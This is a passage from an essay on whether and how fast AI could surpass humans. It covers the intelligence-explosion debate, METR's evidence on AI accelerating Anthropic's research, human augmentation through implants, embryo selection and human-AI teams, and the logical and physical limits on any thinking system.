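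The first two limits apply to both people and machines, and nothing suggests that they lie near the human level. The ceilings on chips and neural networks apply only to machines, but current systems already surpass people at chess and at finding proofs, so in those fields the ceilings must be above the human level. The limit on training data is the most likely to hold machines near the human level in some fields, because a system that learns a craft from human records may learn only what people recorded.

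### Diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks premise 4 needs far more evidence than its defenders have given. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argues that research usually slows because people find the easy ideas first. For example, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that continuing to double the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Genewein and colleagues cite Thorstad when they call sustained runaway growth a strong assumption, and expect frictions to slow that growth into an S-curve at some unknown point.

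Defenders of premise 4 can accept all of this, since $\beta$ already represents the growing difficulty of research. The chip industry sustained its progress by hiring more people over several decades, while AI companies can increase their workforce much faster. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines hardware with the efficiency of algorithms, has been growing about tenfold a year. They multiply a 1.5-fold improvement in computing power per dollar by a 2.5-fold rise in investment and a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency, then round down from 11.25. At tenfold annual growth, a company could run 18 times as many copies of the same AI researcher after 15 months. Reaching that number would take longer if newer models needed more compute per copy.

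Thorstad also points out that exponential increases in computing power have often produced only linear gains in performance. But whether gains are linear depends on the scale used to measure them. Chess engines have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, but Elo is a logarithmic scale, as Ord notes, so the same progress is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Neither scale is obviously the right one for intelligence.

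I think Thorstad's argument does succeed against anyone who treats an explosion as the default. It doesn't show that machines will stop improving.

 With $r = 0.8$ in the table above, there is no explosion, yet ability still rises 30-fold by time 4.9.

### Does intelligence depend on its surroundings?

The AI researcher François Chollet rejects the idea that a machine could keep raising its intelligence by redesigning itself. In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), he argues that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture. Most of what people can do comes from language, tools and knowledge that earlier generations accumulated, so a better brain in the same surroundings would gain little. Chollet adds that science already improves its own tools, yet has advanced at a steady pace despite a huge increase in resources.

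One reply is that AI systems inherit the same culture. They train on much of what people have written, use human software and can work together in large numbers, as OpenAI's agents did on the Navier–Stokes problem. AI research is also mostly digital, so a machine can run many of the experiments itself. Chollet's objection is stronger in fields where knowledge comes from handling materials or dealing with people over many years. A system could become superhuman at AI research and still have to wait to gain that knowledge from experience.

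Chollet later proposed defining intelligence as the ability to learn new skills efficiently. By that definition, a model that scores higher on a benchmark after more training hasn't necessarily become more intelligent.

### Waiting for experiments

Another objection is that AI research needs computing power as well as ideas. Suppose half the time spent on each advance goes to thinking and coding, and the other half to waiting for experiments to run on a fixed stock of chips. Then even infinitely fast researchers would only double the pace.

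More efficient algorithms loosen this constraint by letting the same chips run more experiments. Better researchers may also choose more informative experiments, or find ways to test ideas on small models. But some ideas work on small models and fail on large ones, and the largest experiments become more expensive as the models grow. How much these effects offset one another is hard to settle by argument, so evidence from inside AI companies is especially valuable.

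### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and conducted about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

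The estimate rests partly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the index favours tasks that are easy to check and that progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow. Both would make the acceleration look larger than it was.

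METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. If we simply take 80% of the extra 0.9, AI assistance alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. But the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may explain at least part of the change. The research group Epoch AI found an acceleration on three of four measures of AI progress and linked it to these models. METR also thought that causes other than AI assistance had probably played a large role in late 2025.

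Anthropic employees who used its best internal model reported much bigger effects, estimating that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR gave these informal polls very little weight. Even if the estimates were accurate, a twelvefold speed-up on 55% of the work would only double the overall pace if the rest took as long as before. Bottlenecks would therefore explain the gap between 12 and 2, though exaggeration by the staff could also explain it.

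Counting code gives a similar result. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) calculates that researchers were more than twice as productive, if the new code is as good and concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the calculation.

People still choose what to work on. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled humans at running a well-specified experiment, but is much weaker at judging which goals to pursue. Until that changes, the need for human judgement will limit how fast AI can improve itself.

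METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident, having changed its view several times during the assessment. Outsiders can't check this finding because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

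A doubling in the pace of research also wouldn't by itself show runaway growth, because AI assistance could double the pace once and then leave it there. That would amount to a larger $k$ in the growth equation rather than an $r$ above 1. A pace that kept rising as the models improved would be evidence of a runaway. Knowing how long each generation takes would also help. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, but training runs can overlap, so a new model every month or two doesn't mean that the whole loop takes only that long.

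Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress. On 10 November the company announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It said explicitly that it had not based this on observations of current models. A day earlier, in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had judged that the model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the two statements are compatible, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

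METR examined only Anthropic, so its findings may not hold for other companies. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI has said it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher that can help advance deep learning by March 2028. We can infer little from that goal about how much AI speeds up the company's research now. Genewein and colleagues say that the automation of AI research has only just begun.

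Forecasters have tended to expect less acceleration than METR found. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up. Mowshowitz thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

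Mowshowitz also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Both forecasts assume recent trends will continue, and METR's uncertainty about bottlenecks is a reason to treat the dates with caution.

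## Could augmented humans keep pace?

If machines soon lead their own development, as Mowshowitz and Todd expect, people's abilities will also have to grow quickly to keep up. Some writers have long hoped that the leading intellects will be augmented humans, who use thinking tools, implants or altered biology to extend their abilities well beyond the natural range.

The psychologist Licklider (1960) predicted in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* that people and computers would soon think in close partnership. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the routine work. In 1957 he had recorded how he spent his working time, and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, for example by finding information and plotting graphs. If a computer had done all of that instantly, he would have worked $1/0.15 \approx 6.7$ times as fast.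 To go any faster, he would have needed the computer to do some of the thinking too.

Licklider conceded "dominance in the distant future" to machines alone, and argued only for a period of human-computer partnership before then. A military study group had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. Licklider reckoned this left about five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

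In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), the engineer Douglas Engelbart treated a trained person and their language, tools and methods as a single system that could become more capable while the brain stayed the same. To show how much tools matter, he tied a pencil to a brick and measured how much more slowly people wrote with it. He also wanted researchers to use their own inventions to build better ones, a human version of Good's loop.

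Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, listed four routes to superhuman intelligence in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). Two of them would augment people, either by linking them very closely to computers or by improving their biology. He called this intelligence amplification and thought it might be an easier route than building an AI from scratch.

### Connecting brains to computers

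A brain–computer interface reads signals from the brain, and some designs also send signals back. The best results so far have come from helping people who have lost the ability to speak. *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (Willett et al., 2023) reports decoding one woman's attempted speech at 62 words per minute, with about 24% of the words wrong. *A high-performance neuroprosthesis for speech decoding and avatar control* (Metzger et al., 2023) reports 78 words per minute, with a similar error rate and a much smaller vocabulary. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* (Card et al., 2024) reports getting 97.5% of words right at about 32 words per minute.

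People talk at roughly 150 words per minute. These implants transformed their users' lives, but a healthy person would have communicated more slowly with one than by talking.

Faster implants might not make anyone much cleverer. Bostrom points out in *Superintelligence* that the eye already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second, and that a large region of the brain is devoted to interpreting them. He argues, in a passage reproduced in *A visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence*, that extra data would do little to speed up thinking and learning unless engineers also upgraded the neural machinery that interprets it. Because that machinery includes almost all of the brain, upgrading it would amount to building an artificial general intelligence, which could just as well run outside the skull.

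His argument is strong for reading but weaker for memory or concentration, where a modest implant might help. At 240 words per minute, a person needs more than six hours to read a 90,000-word book, while today's language models can take in several books within seconds, as Genewein and colleagues note.

### Selecting embryos

The genetic route starts with in vitro fertilisation (IVF), which usually produces several embryos. A laboratory reads each embryo's DNA and computes a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants. The parents then choose the embryo with the highest predicted intelligence. The expected gain over a random choice is roughly

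$$\text{gain} = m_n \, \sigma \, r$$

where $m_n$ is the expected largest value among $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution, $\sigma$ is the spread of genetic differences between siblings in IQ points, and $r$ is the correlation between the score and those differences.

The best-known estimates come from Shulman and Bostrom's *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). According to the blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), they used a spread of 7.5 points and estimated that selecting the best of ten embryos would gain 11.5 points. The formula gives the same gain for a perfect score ($r = 1$), since $m_{10}$ is about 1.54.

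Real scores are far from perfect. In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) estimated an average gain of about 2.5 points with the technology of the time. In September 2026 the startup Nucleus Genomics announced a better score and advertised a figure of 14 points. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) explains that this is the expected gap between the best and worst of ten embryos. The expected gain over an average embryo is half that, about 7 points, and with five embryos it is about 5. Both gains imply that $\sigma r$ is about 4.6, which can be used to extend the company's claim to other numbers of embryos.

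| Embryos | Gain with a perfect score | Gain on Nucleus's figures |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 8.7 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 7.1 |
| 100 | 18.8 | 11.6 |
| 1,000 | 24.3 | 15.0 |

A typical IVF cycle yields about five viable embryos, so only the top rows are realistic today. Some of the gain also disappears when the best embryo fails to implant. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* modelled these losses with the scores available in 2016 and found gains of less than one point.

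The claims for current scores are disputed. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* calculated that selecting among ten embryos could add at most about 6 IQ points, based on an estimate that common variants explain at most 14% of IQ differences within families. Nucleus reports 19%, but that figure adjusts for the test's unreliability and the 14% may not, so the two don't necessarily conflict. The advertising industry's watchdog found that Nucleus had not shown it could identify the embryo with the highest IQ, and the company said it would appeal. The main American society for fertility doctors says nobody should use polygenic screening clinically yet.

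Small gains could still matter if many people had them. If a whole generation's average IQ rose by 7 points and the spread stayed the same, about four times as many people would score above 145. But a child selected in December 2026 would not finish a doctorate until the early 2050s. Shulman and Bostrom expected selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years.

They saw more potential in iterated embryo selection. Scientists would take stem cells from the best embryos, turn them into sperm and eggs, combine those into new embryos and select again. Each round might take six months or less, so many generations could fit into a few years. *New Paper*, a notice from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), suggests that, apart from copying a brain into software, this might be the only form of intelligence amplification strong enough to affect how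 the first general AI turns out.

*Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimates that the technique is more than ten years away and would cost perhaps $1 million to $100 million. The children would then need another two decades to grow up and learn, whereas a company can copy a trained AI system, including its memories, as soon as it has the hardware.

### What happened to the chess teams

AI assistants are a much faster way to augment people, because each new model can reach users within days. If people and machines have different strengths, a team of both might also outperform either one alone.

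Chess is the classic test. Vinge suggested in 1993 that tournaments admit teams of people and computers, and in 1998 Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in a match where both players could consult a computer. Kasparov recalls in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) that he had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess a month earlier but drew this match 3–3. The computers cancelled out much of his advantage in calculation.

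In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online "freestyle" chess tournament that allowed any mixture of people and machines. Their opponents included grandmasters who also had computers. The amateurs were better at running the engines and deciding which to trust. Kasparov concluded that a weak player using a computer with a good process could beat both a strong computer alone and a strong player using a computer with a worse process.

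The advantage faded as engines improved. A person can help an engine only by noticing its mistakes, and those became rare. Nakamura and his older engine lost to Stockfish in 2014, and by the late 2010s engines playing alone could match the teams. Correspondence chess still allows computer help, and nearly all of its top games now end in draws. Teams therefore stayed ahead for perhaps 10 to 20 years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. The period could be shorter in fields where AI is improving faster than chess engines did.

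### Is a person with AI better than AI alone?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports the differences as Hedges' $g$, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

On average, people working with AI did better than people alone ($g = 0.64$). But they did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better ($g = -0.23$, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

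The average combines very different results for two kinds of task. When people had to choose from a fixed set of options, the combination did worse than the better of the human or the machine alone ($g = -0.27$). When they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image, it did better ($g = 0.19$). That gain rests on only 34 results and could be due to chance, although the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative tasks divide more naturally, with a person supplying the idea and the machine filling in routine detail.

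It mattered even more which partner was stronger. Combinations beat both partners when the human was better alone ($g = 0.46$), and fell short of the AI when the AI was better ($g = -0.54$). One set of experiments in the review shows both results:

| Task | AI alone | Human alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

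If the person's and the machine's errors were independent, at least one of them would have been right about 95% of the time on the bird task and 88% on the hotel reviews. So the teams judging reviews usually had a correct answer available, but people who were bad at spotting fake reviews were also bad at knowing when to trust the machine.

This gets harder as machines improve. Suppose an AI is right with probability $p$, and a person corrects a fraction $c$ of its errors but spoils a fraction $w$ of its correct answers. The person helps only if

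$$(1-p)\,c > p\,w$$

If the machine is right 99% of the time ($p = 0.99$), a person who catches half of its errors does more harm than good if they also wrongly overrule more than about one in 200 of its correct answers.

Later studies with stronger models found much the same problem. Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 doctors difficult cases. Doctors using GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those using only conventional resources and 92% for GPT-4 alone. Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, tested 1,298 members of the public on medical scenarios. The models alone named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time, but people using them did so less than 34.5% of the time. Users often left out important details or failed to act on good suggestions.

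Experts don't always benefit either. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced software developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them about 20% faster. METR had difficulty repeating the trial because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. By early 2026, METR thought AI probably did speed developers up, but its data were too biased to estimate by how much.

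The mathematics of 2026 suggests that the most useful human contribution has moved away from checking individual answers. People contributed little to OpenAI's October results beyond choosing the problems, whereas Alpöge steered Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis. The meta-analysis left out tasks that neither partner can do alone, so it could not have included a case like his. Its finding is therefore little evidence about whether a first-rate expert can get more out of a machine on the hardest problems.

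### When people have nothing to add

If Alpöge's work with Claude counts as human performance, the best human performance in number theory jumped in November 2026. When humans are allowed to use AI, the human benchmark rises every time the machines improve. This is why Genewein and colleagues, in their main definition of superintelligence, limit humans to the tools available in 2010.

Their alternative definition, "human obsolescence", lets people use any tools. A machine meets the definition once a large group of such people can add virtually nothing to its performance.

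To meet the definition, a machine must be so good that even the people who use it best can't improve on it. The experiments above don't show that AI has reached this point, even where people made the results worse. A doctor who scores 76% with a model that scores 92% on its own could have matched it by accepting its answers. Genewein and colleagues think this could be a much higher bar than their own, because people might keep using AI to extend their abilities far into the superhuman range. Machines may already be close to meeting the definition in chess, but they didn't meet it in mathematics in November, if Alpöge's account of his own part is right.

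Genewein and colleagues reply that even past that point, somebody would have to use the machine for ends that people find worthwhile. Licklider gave people the same role, though he added "at least in the early years".

The reply is right about aims, because somebody has to want a proof or a cure, and a machine's greater skill at finding one doesn't determine which to look for first. But choosing an aim takes much less skill than achieving it, so augmented humans could keep choosing the aims and still fall far behind in achieving them.

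The job of judging results is harder for people to keep. A mathematician who spent one day on each of OpenAI's 722 October manuscripts would need almost two years to check them all. Software can do much of this checking when the task is verifiable. For a novel, the reader's taste remains the standard, but a machine might learn to predict that taste well enough to choose between drafts without asking the reader.

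## What do logic and physics forbid to any thinking system?

Even a machine that had nothing left to learn from people would face limits that no better design could remove. Logicians found some of them in the 1930s, before anyone had built an electronic computer. Others come from physics, because every calculation takes time and energy.

### A program that no program can analyse

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no single method can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. This question is called the halting problem.

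Suppose somebody has written a program, H, to determine whether any given program stops on a given input. A programmer could then write a program, D, that takes the text of another program, uses H to check whether that program stops when given its own text, and does the opposite. If H's output is "stops", D runs forever, and if it is "runs forever", D stops. When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of whatever H predicts, so H is wrong about at least one program.

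The theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, but people and machines can still analyse particular programs. For example, mathematicians can write a program that tests the whole numbers one by one against a certain inequality and stops at the first number that fails. Such a number exists only if the Riemann hypothesis is false. Nobody knew whether the program would ever stop until November 2026, when Alpöge's proof showed that it won't.

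Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, from 1931, shows that any consistent formal system with a modest amount of arithmetic has statements it can neither prove nor disprove. A formal system consists of axioms and rules of proof that a machine could check, and it is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation.

The halting problem shows why a system that proves only truths must leave some statements unsettled. If such a system could prove or disprove every statement of the form "this program stops", anyone could solve the halting problem by listing all possible proofs in order until one settled the case. But no procedure can solve the halting problem for every program. Gödel's own proof constructs a sentence that amounts to "this sentence has no proof in the system". A consistent system cannot prove it, so the sentence is true.

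A statement that one formal system can't prove always has a proof in another, if only because somebody can add it as an axiom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* notes that people often misread the theorem as showing that some truths have no proof at all. The standard axioms of set theory are more than enough for all ordinary mathematics, and some theories, including a standard version of Euclidean geometry, are complete. Incompleteness didn't stop the AI systems of 2026 from settling hundreds of open problems, many of them with proofs in Lean, itself a formal system.

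### Are human minds exempt?

The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows minds are not machines. If he was right, the theorem limits machines but not people.

His argument starts from a machine that produces truths of arithmetic. Its operations correspond to a formal system with a Gödel sentence, which the machine can never produce. A person who understands the theorem can see that the sentence is true, so the person's mind is not that machine. Adding the sentence to the machine's axioms only creates a different machine with a new Gödel sentence. The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in 1989 and went on to claim that consciousness must arise from quantum processes.

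The standard reply is that the Gödel sentence is sure to be true only if the system is consistent. Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. If human reasoning corresponds to a formal system, people can't use that reasoning to prove the system consistent either. They can show that the Gödel sentence is true if the system is consistent, but a machine can usually prove that too.

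Lucas answered that people's contradictions are mistakes, which they drop once they notice them. But even a very careful logician can miss one. Gottlob Frege spent years building arithmetic on axioms from which Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction in 1902.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* describes two other replies. Paul Benacerraf pointed out that the system behind human arithmetic, if there is one, may be too complicated for anyone to write down its Gödel sentence. C. H. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula", which everyone except Lucas can consistently assert. That hardly shows that Lucas's mind is inferior to theirs.

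These replies leave Lucas without a reason to think people are exempt, though they don't prove that minds are machines. Lucas himself claimed only that a mind was better than a machine "in one respect". A machine that couldn't produce its own Gödel sentence could still outperform every living mathematician at everything else.

The theorem limits machines that never contradict themselves, and today's language models sometimes do. Turing said in a 1947 lecture that a machine can't be both infallible and intelligent. An AI system can guess, make mistakes and try new axioms, much as mathematicians do.

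### The forecast that defeats itself

Turing's contrary program has a simple physical counterpart. Suppose a forecaster must announce at eleven o'clock whether a lamp will be on at noon. A circuit picks up the announcement and does the opposite. Write $P = 1$ if the forecast is "on" and $P = 0$ if it is "off", and let $A$ describe the lamp in the same way. The circuit guarantees that

$$A = 1 - P$$

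A correct forecast needs $P = A$, which gives $P = 1/2$, and that is not a permitted answer. A more intelligent forecaster would do no better. But someone else who knew what the forecaster would announce could predict the lamp perfectly, as long as the circuit didn't receive that second forecast.

Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that a published election forecast can still come true if small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in the vote. Suppose a transport office announces that $p$ per cent of drivers will use a bridge tomorrow, and the announcement puts some of them off, so that the true figure is $80 - p/2$. Solving $p = 80 - p/2$ gives about 53.3, so the office will be right if it announces 53.3%. The lamp has no such solution because the circuit jumps from one extreme to the other.

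Karl Popper argued in 1950 that even a machine obeying classical physics could not fully predict itself. It would need a complete and current description of its own state, but storing each new piece of the description would change that state.

Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argued that a person can defeat a prediction even if it is kept secret. He imagined a chooser who wants above all to prove a predictor wrong and who knows everything the predictor knows. The chooser can work out the prediction and then do something else. This is more reliable than choosing at random among $n$ options, which would match the prediction $1/n$ of the time. Scriven concluded that some human behaviour is unpredictable in principle.

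David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in 1966 that this argument depends on an unstated premise, that both sides have enough computing power to finish their calculations. How much each needs depends on how much the other has. As a simple illustration, suppose the predictor must trace each of the chooser's $a$ steps of calculation and then take at least one more, so that it needs $p \geq a + 1$ steps. The chooser must likewise trace the predictor's steps, so $a \geq p + 1$. No pair of numbers satisfies both conditions, so one of the two will run out of time. Whoever can calculate more has the advantage.

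Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, accept that for every predictor there is some chooser it can't predict. But Scriven needed a single chooser whom no predictor could predict, and they deny that there is one. Their reply seems right for secret forecasts, though it would not help a forecaster who had to announce the forecast to the lamp. It also suggests that people who hope to outwit a much faster machine by thinking ahead might do better to toss a coin.

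### No universal predictor

Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, turned the self-defeating forecast into a theorem that doesn't depend on anyone's motives or computing speed. Let $U$ be the set of all possible histories of the universe. An inference device has two parts, each of which depends on which history $u$ is the real one. $X(u)$ is the way the device is set up, including the question it has to answer, and $Y(u)$ is its answer, with 1 for yes and −1 for no. The device can infer some quantity $\Gamma$ if, for every value $\gamma$ that $\Gamma$ can take, there is a set-up $x$ such that in all histories with $X(u) = x$,

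$$Y(u) = 1 \quad \text{if and only if} \quad \Gamma(u) = \gamma$$

In other words, setting it up correctly guarantees a correct answer.

The device can't infer its own answer $Y$. If $\Gamma$ is $Y$ and the question is whether $\Gamma$ is −1, then to be correct the device would have to answer yes exactly when its answer is no.

The question doesn't have to mention the device openly. Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force and position in nature and could therefore calculate the whole future. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) considers the set of all states the universe could be in at noon if this intellect had earlier answered "yes". We then ask the intellect whether the universe at noon will be outside that set. If it answers "yes", the universe will be inside the set, and if it answers "no", the universe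 will be outside it, so either answer is wrong.

This would be true even in a deterministic universe without chaos or quantum mechanics, and even if someone had programmed the correct answer into the device. Adding a second device to handle the questions the first cannot answer correctly would not help, because the two together count as one device, which also has a question it cannot answer correctly.

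David Wolpert also proved that two devices can't infer each other if each can be set up in any way regardless of how the other is set up. Suppose Bob must say whether Alice is answering "yes", while Alice must say whether Bob is *not* answering "yes". Bob is right only if their answers match, and Alice only if they differ, so they can't both be right. A machine and a person therefore can't both predict each other perfectly, although the theorem allows one of them to.

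The theorem therefore rules out a universal predictor inside the world it predicts, but it allows very good predictors. Each device has at least one question it can't be sure of answering correctly, yet it could fail on that question and still be right about every storm and election for a century. Wolpert points out that his limits often don't matter in practice, because people usually want answers to particular questions, and for any one quantity there could be a device that infers it. The theorem also applies to human forecasters.

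In *Dual Computational Horizons* (2025), Abhisek Ganguly combines incompleteness with chaos, which makes small forecast errors grow rapidly. He argues that a consistent reasoning system can't work out, for every chaotic environment, how far ahead its own forecasts will stay accurate. It would have to check every possible starting state at every future time, a task he likens to the halting problem.

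He offers a proof sketch and calls the limits "structural rather than architectural", meaning that more computing power or a different design would not remove them. The crucial step is unfinished, because he asserts the link to the halting problem without showing how to turn one problem into the other. Even a complete proof would rule out only a method that works in every case. Weather forecasters can't prove how far ahead they can predict, but they estimate it well by comparing old forecasts with what happened, and a machine could do the same.

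### The best agent that nobody can build

If no agent can be perfect, the best possible one is still worth describing. In the early 2000s the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined an ideal agent called AIXI, and he and Shane Legg later used it to define a scale of intelligence. The score of an agent $\pi$ is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

The sum runs over every environment $\mu$ that a computer could simulate. Each environment includes a world and a rule for giving rewards. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward the agent can expect there. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment, so simple environments count for more. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program about one in a million.

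AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score. It first treats all these environments as hypotheses about where it is, then lowers the probability of those that fit its observations badly. It always chooses the action with the highest expected future reward. Genewein and colleagues note that it explores only when it expects the new information to increase that reward.

A simpler predictor of the same kind shows how quickly such an agent could learn. It reads a sequence of zeros and ones produced by a $K$-bit program and always predicts the digit with more weight behind it. Each time it is wrong, it discards at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight starts at no more than 1 and can never fall below the true program's weight of $2^{-K}$, so the predictor makes at most $K$ mistakes, or 1,000 for a 1,000-bit program.

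Nobody can build a Solomonoff predictor, because no computer can calculate its predictions. Some candidate programs run forever without producing the next digit, and identifying all of them would require solving the halting problem. AIXI is incomputable for much the same reason.

AIXI is still useful as an upper bound, because no person or machine can have a higher weighted average score over all environments, although a specialised program may beat it at a particular task. It is of little use as a plan for building anything. Genewein and colleagues compare it to thermodynamics, which does not explain how to build an engine. Researchers have designed computable approximations of AIXI that improve with more computing power, but the brute-force versions need rapidly growing amounts of it for steady gains.

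The original theory also leaves out the problem Wolpert studied. AIXI models only computable environments, and since AIXI is not computable, it can't model a world that contains AIXI. A 2025 extension of the theory covers agents that are part of their own environment.

### What energy and matter allow

Physics limits how much any real system can compute. Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, which depends on the temperature $T$. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the minimum is

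$$E = k_B T \ln 2 \approx (1.38 \times 10^{-23}) \times 300 \times 0.693 \approx 2.9 \times 10^{-21} \text{ joules}$$

where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant. The human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, or 20 joules a second. That would pay for

$$\frac{20}{2.9 \times 10^{-21}} \approx 7 \times 10^{21}$$

erasures every second.

Estimates of the computing needed to match the brain are far lower. Joseph Carlsmith, in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), judged that $10^{15}$ arithmetic operations per second would more likely than not be enough, given the right software. Estimates based on the brain's known mechanisms mostly ranged from $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$. Landauer's figure is seven million times $10^{15}$.

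The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because one is for bit erasures and the other is for arithmetic operations. An ordinary chip may erase hundreds or thousands of bits in a single operation. In principle a computer could avoid most erasures by running its steps reversibly, and Landauer's limit would then not cap its speed. Carlsmith was also estimating what a computer would need to perform the brain's tasks, and neurons don't do arithmetic in this sense. But the gap is large enough to remain despite much of this uncertainty. If every operation erased a thousand bits, 20 watts would still allow $7 \times 10^{18}$ operations per second, or 7,000 times Carlsmith's figure.

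Today's chips are far from this limit. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, performs about $10^{15}$ low-precision operations per second on 700 watts, so by Carlsmith's estimate it uses 35 times as much power as a brain for the same computation. Machines can make up for this by using more power, and a 100-megawatt data centre draws as much as five million brains.

Two other limits are even more remote. Hans Bremermann calculated in 1962 that a kilogram of matter can process at most $c^2/h \approx 1.4 \times 10^{50}$ bits per second, where $c$ is the speed of light and $h$ is Planck's constant. A machine could reach that rate only by converting its entire mass into energy for computing.

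Jacob Bekenstein's bound from 1981 limits how much information fits into a region of radius $R$ containing energy $E$:

$$I \leq \frac{2\pi R E}{\hbar c \ln 2} \text{ bits}$$

Here $\hbar$ is $h/2\pi$. For something with the mass and size of a brain (1.4 kilograms within a radius of 6.7 centimetres), the bound is about $2.4 \times 10^{42}$ bits. If each of the brain's roughly $10^{14}$ synapses stored five bits, the total would be $5 \times 10^{14}$ bits. The bound is nearly $5 \times 10^{27}$ times higher than that.

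### How much headroom is left?

All of these limits are far above the human level. Logic forbids some tasks, such as analysing every program or predicting everything, but no person can do them either. The physical limits allow thousands or millions of times more computation per watt than the brain seems to need, and a machine with a bigger power supply could do far more in total.

However, extra computation doesn't improve performance at a fixed rate. A one-kilogram computer running at Bremermann's limit, and examining one line of play per operation, would need about $2 \times 10^{62}$ years to go through Shannon's $10^{120}$ chess games. Storing a best move for each of the $10^{43}$ positions would take more information than Bekenstein's bound allows in a kilogram of matter 20 centimetres across. Physics therefore rules out solving chess by either method on a machine of that size, yet chess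 programs beat every human.

Time may be the physical limit closest to human performance. Genewein and colleagues point out that the world runs in real time, and that experiments must run their full length unless someone can simulate them precisely enough. A trial that measures whether patients survive for five years takes five years, even if a superhuman machine designs it.

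## How far ahead can anyone predict a chaotic system?

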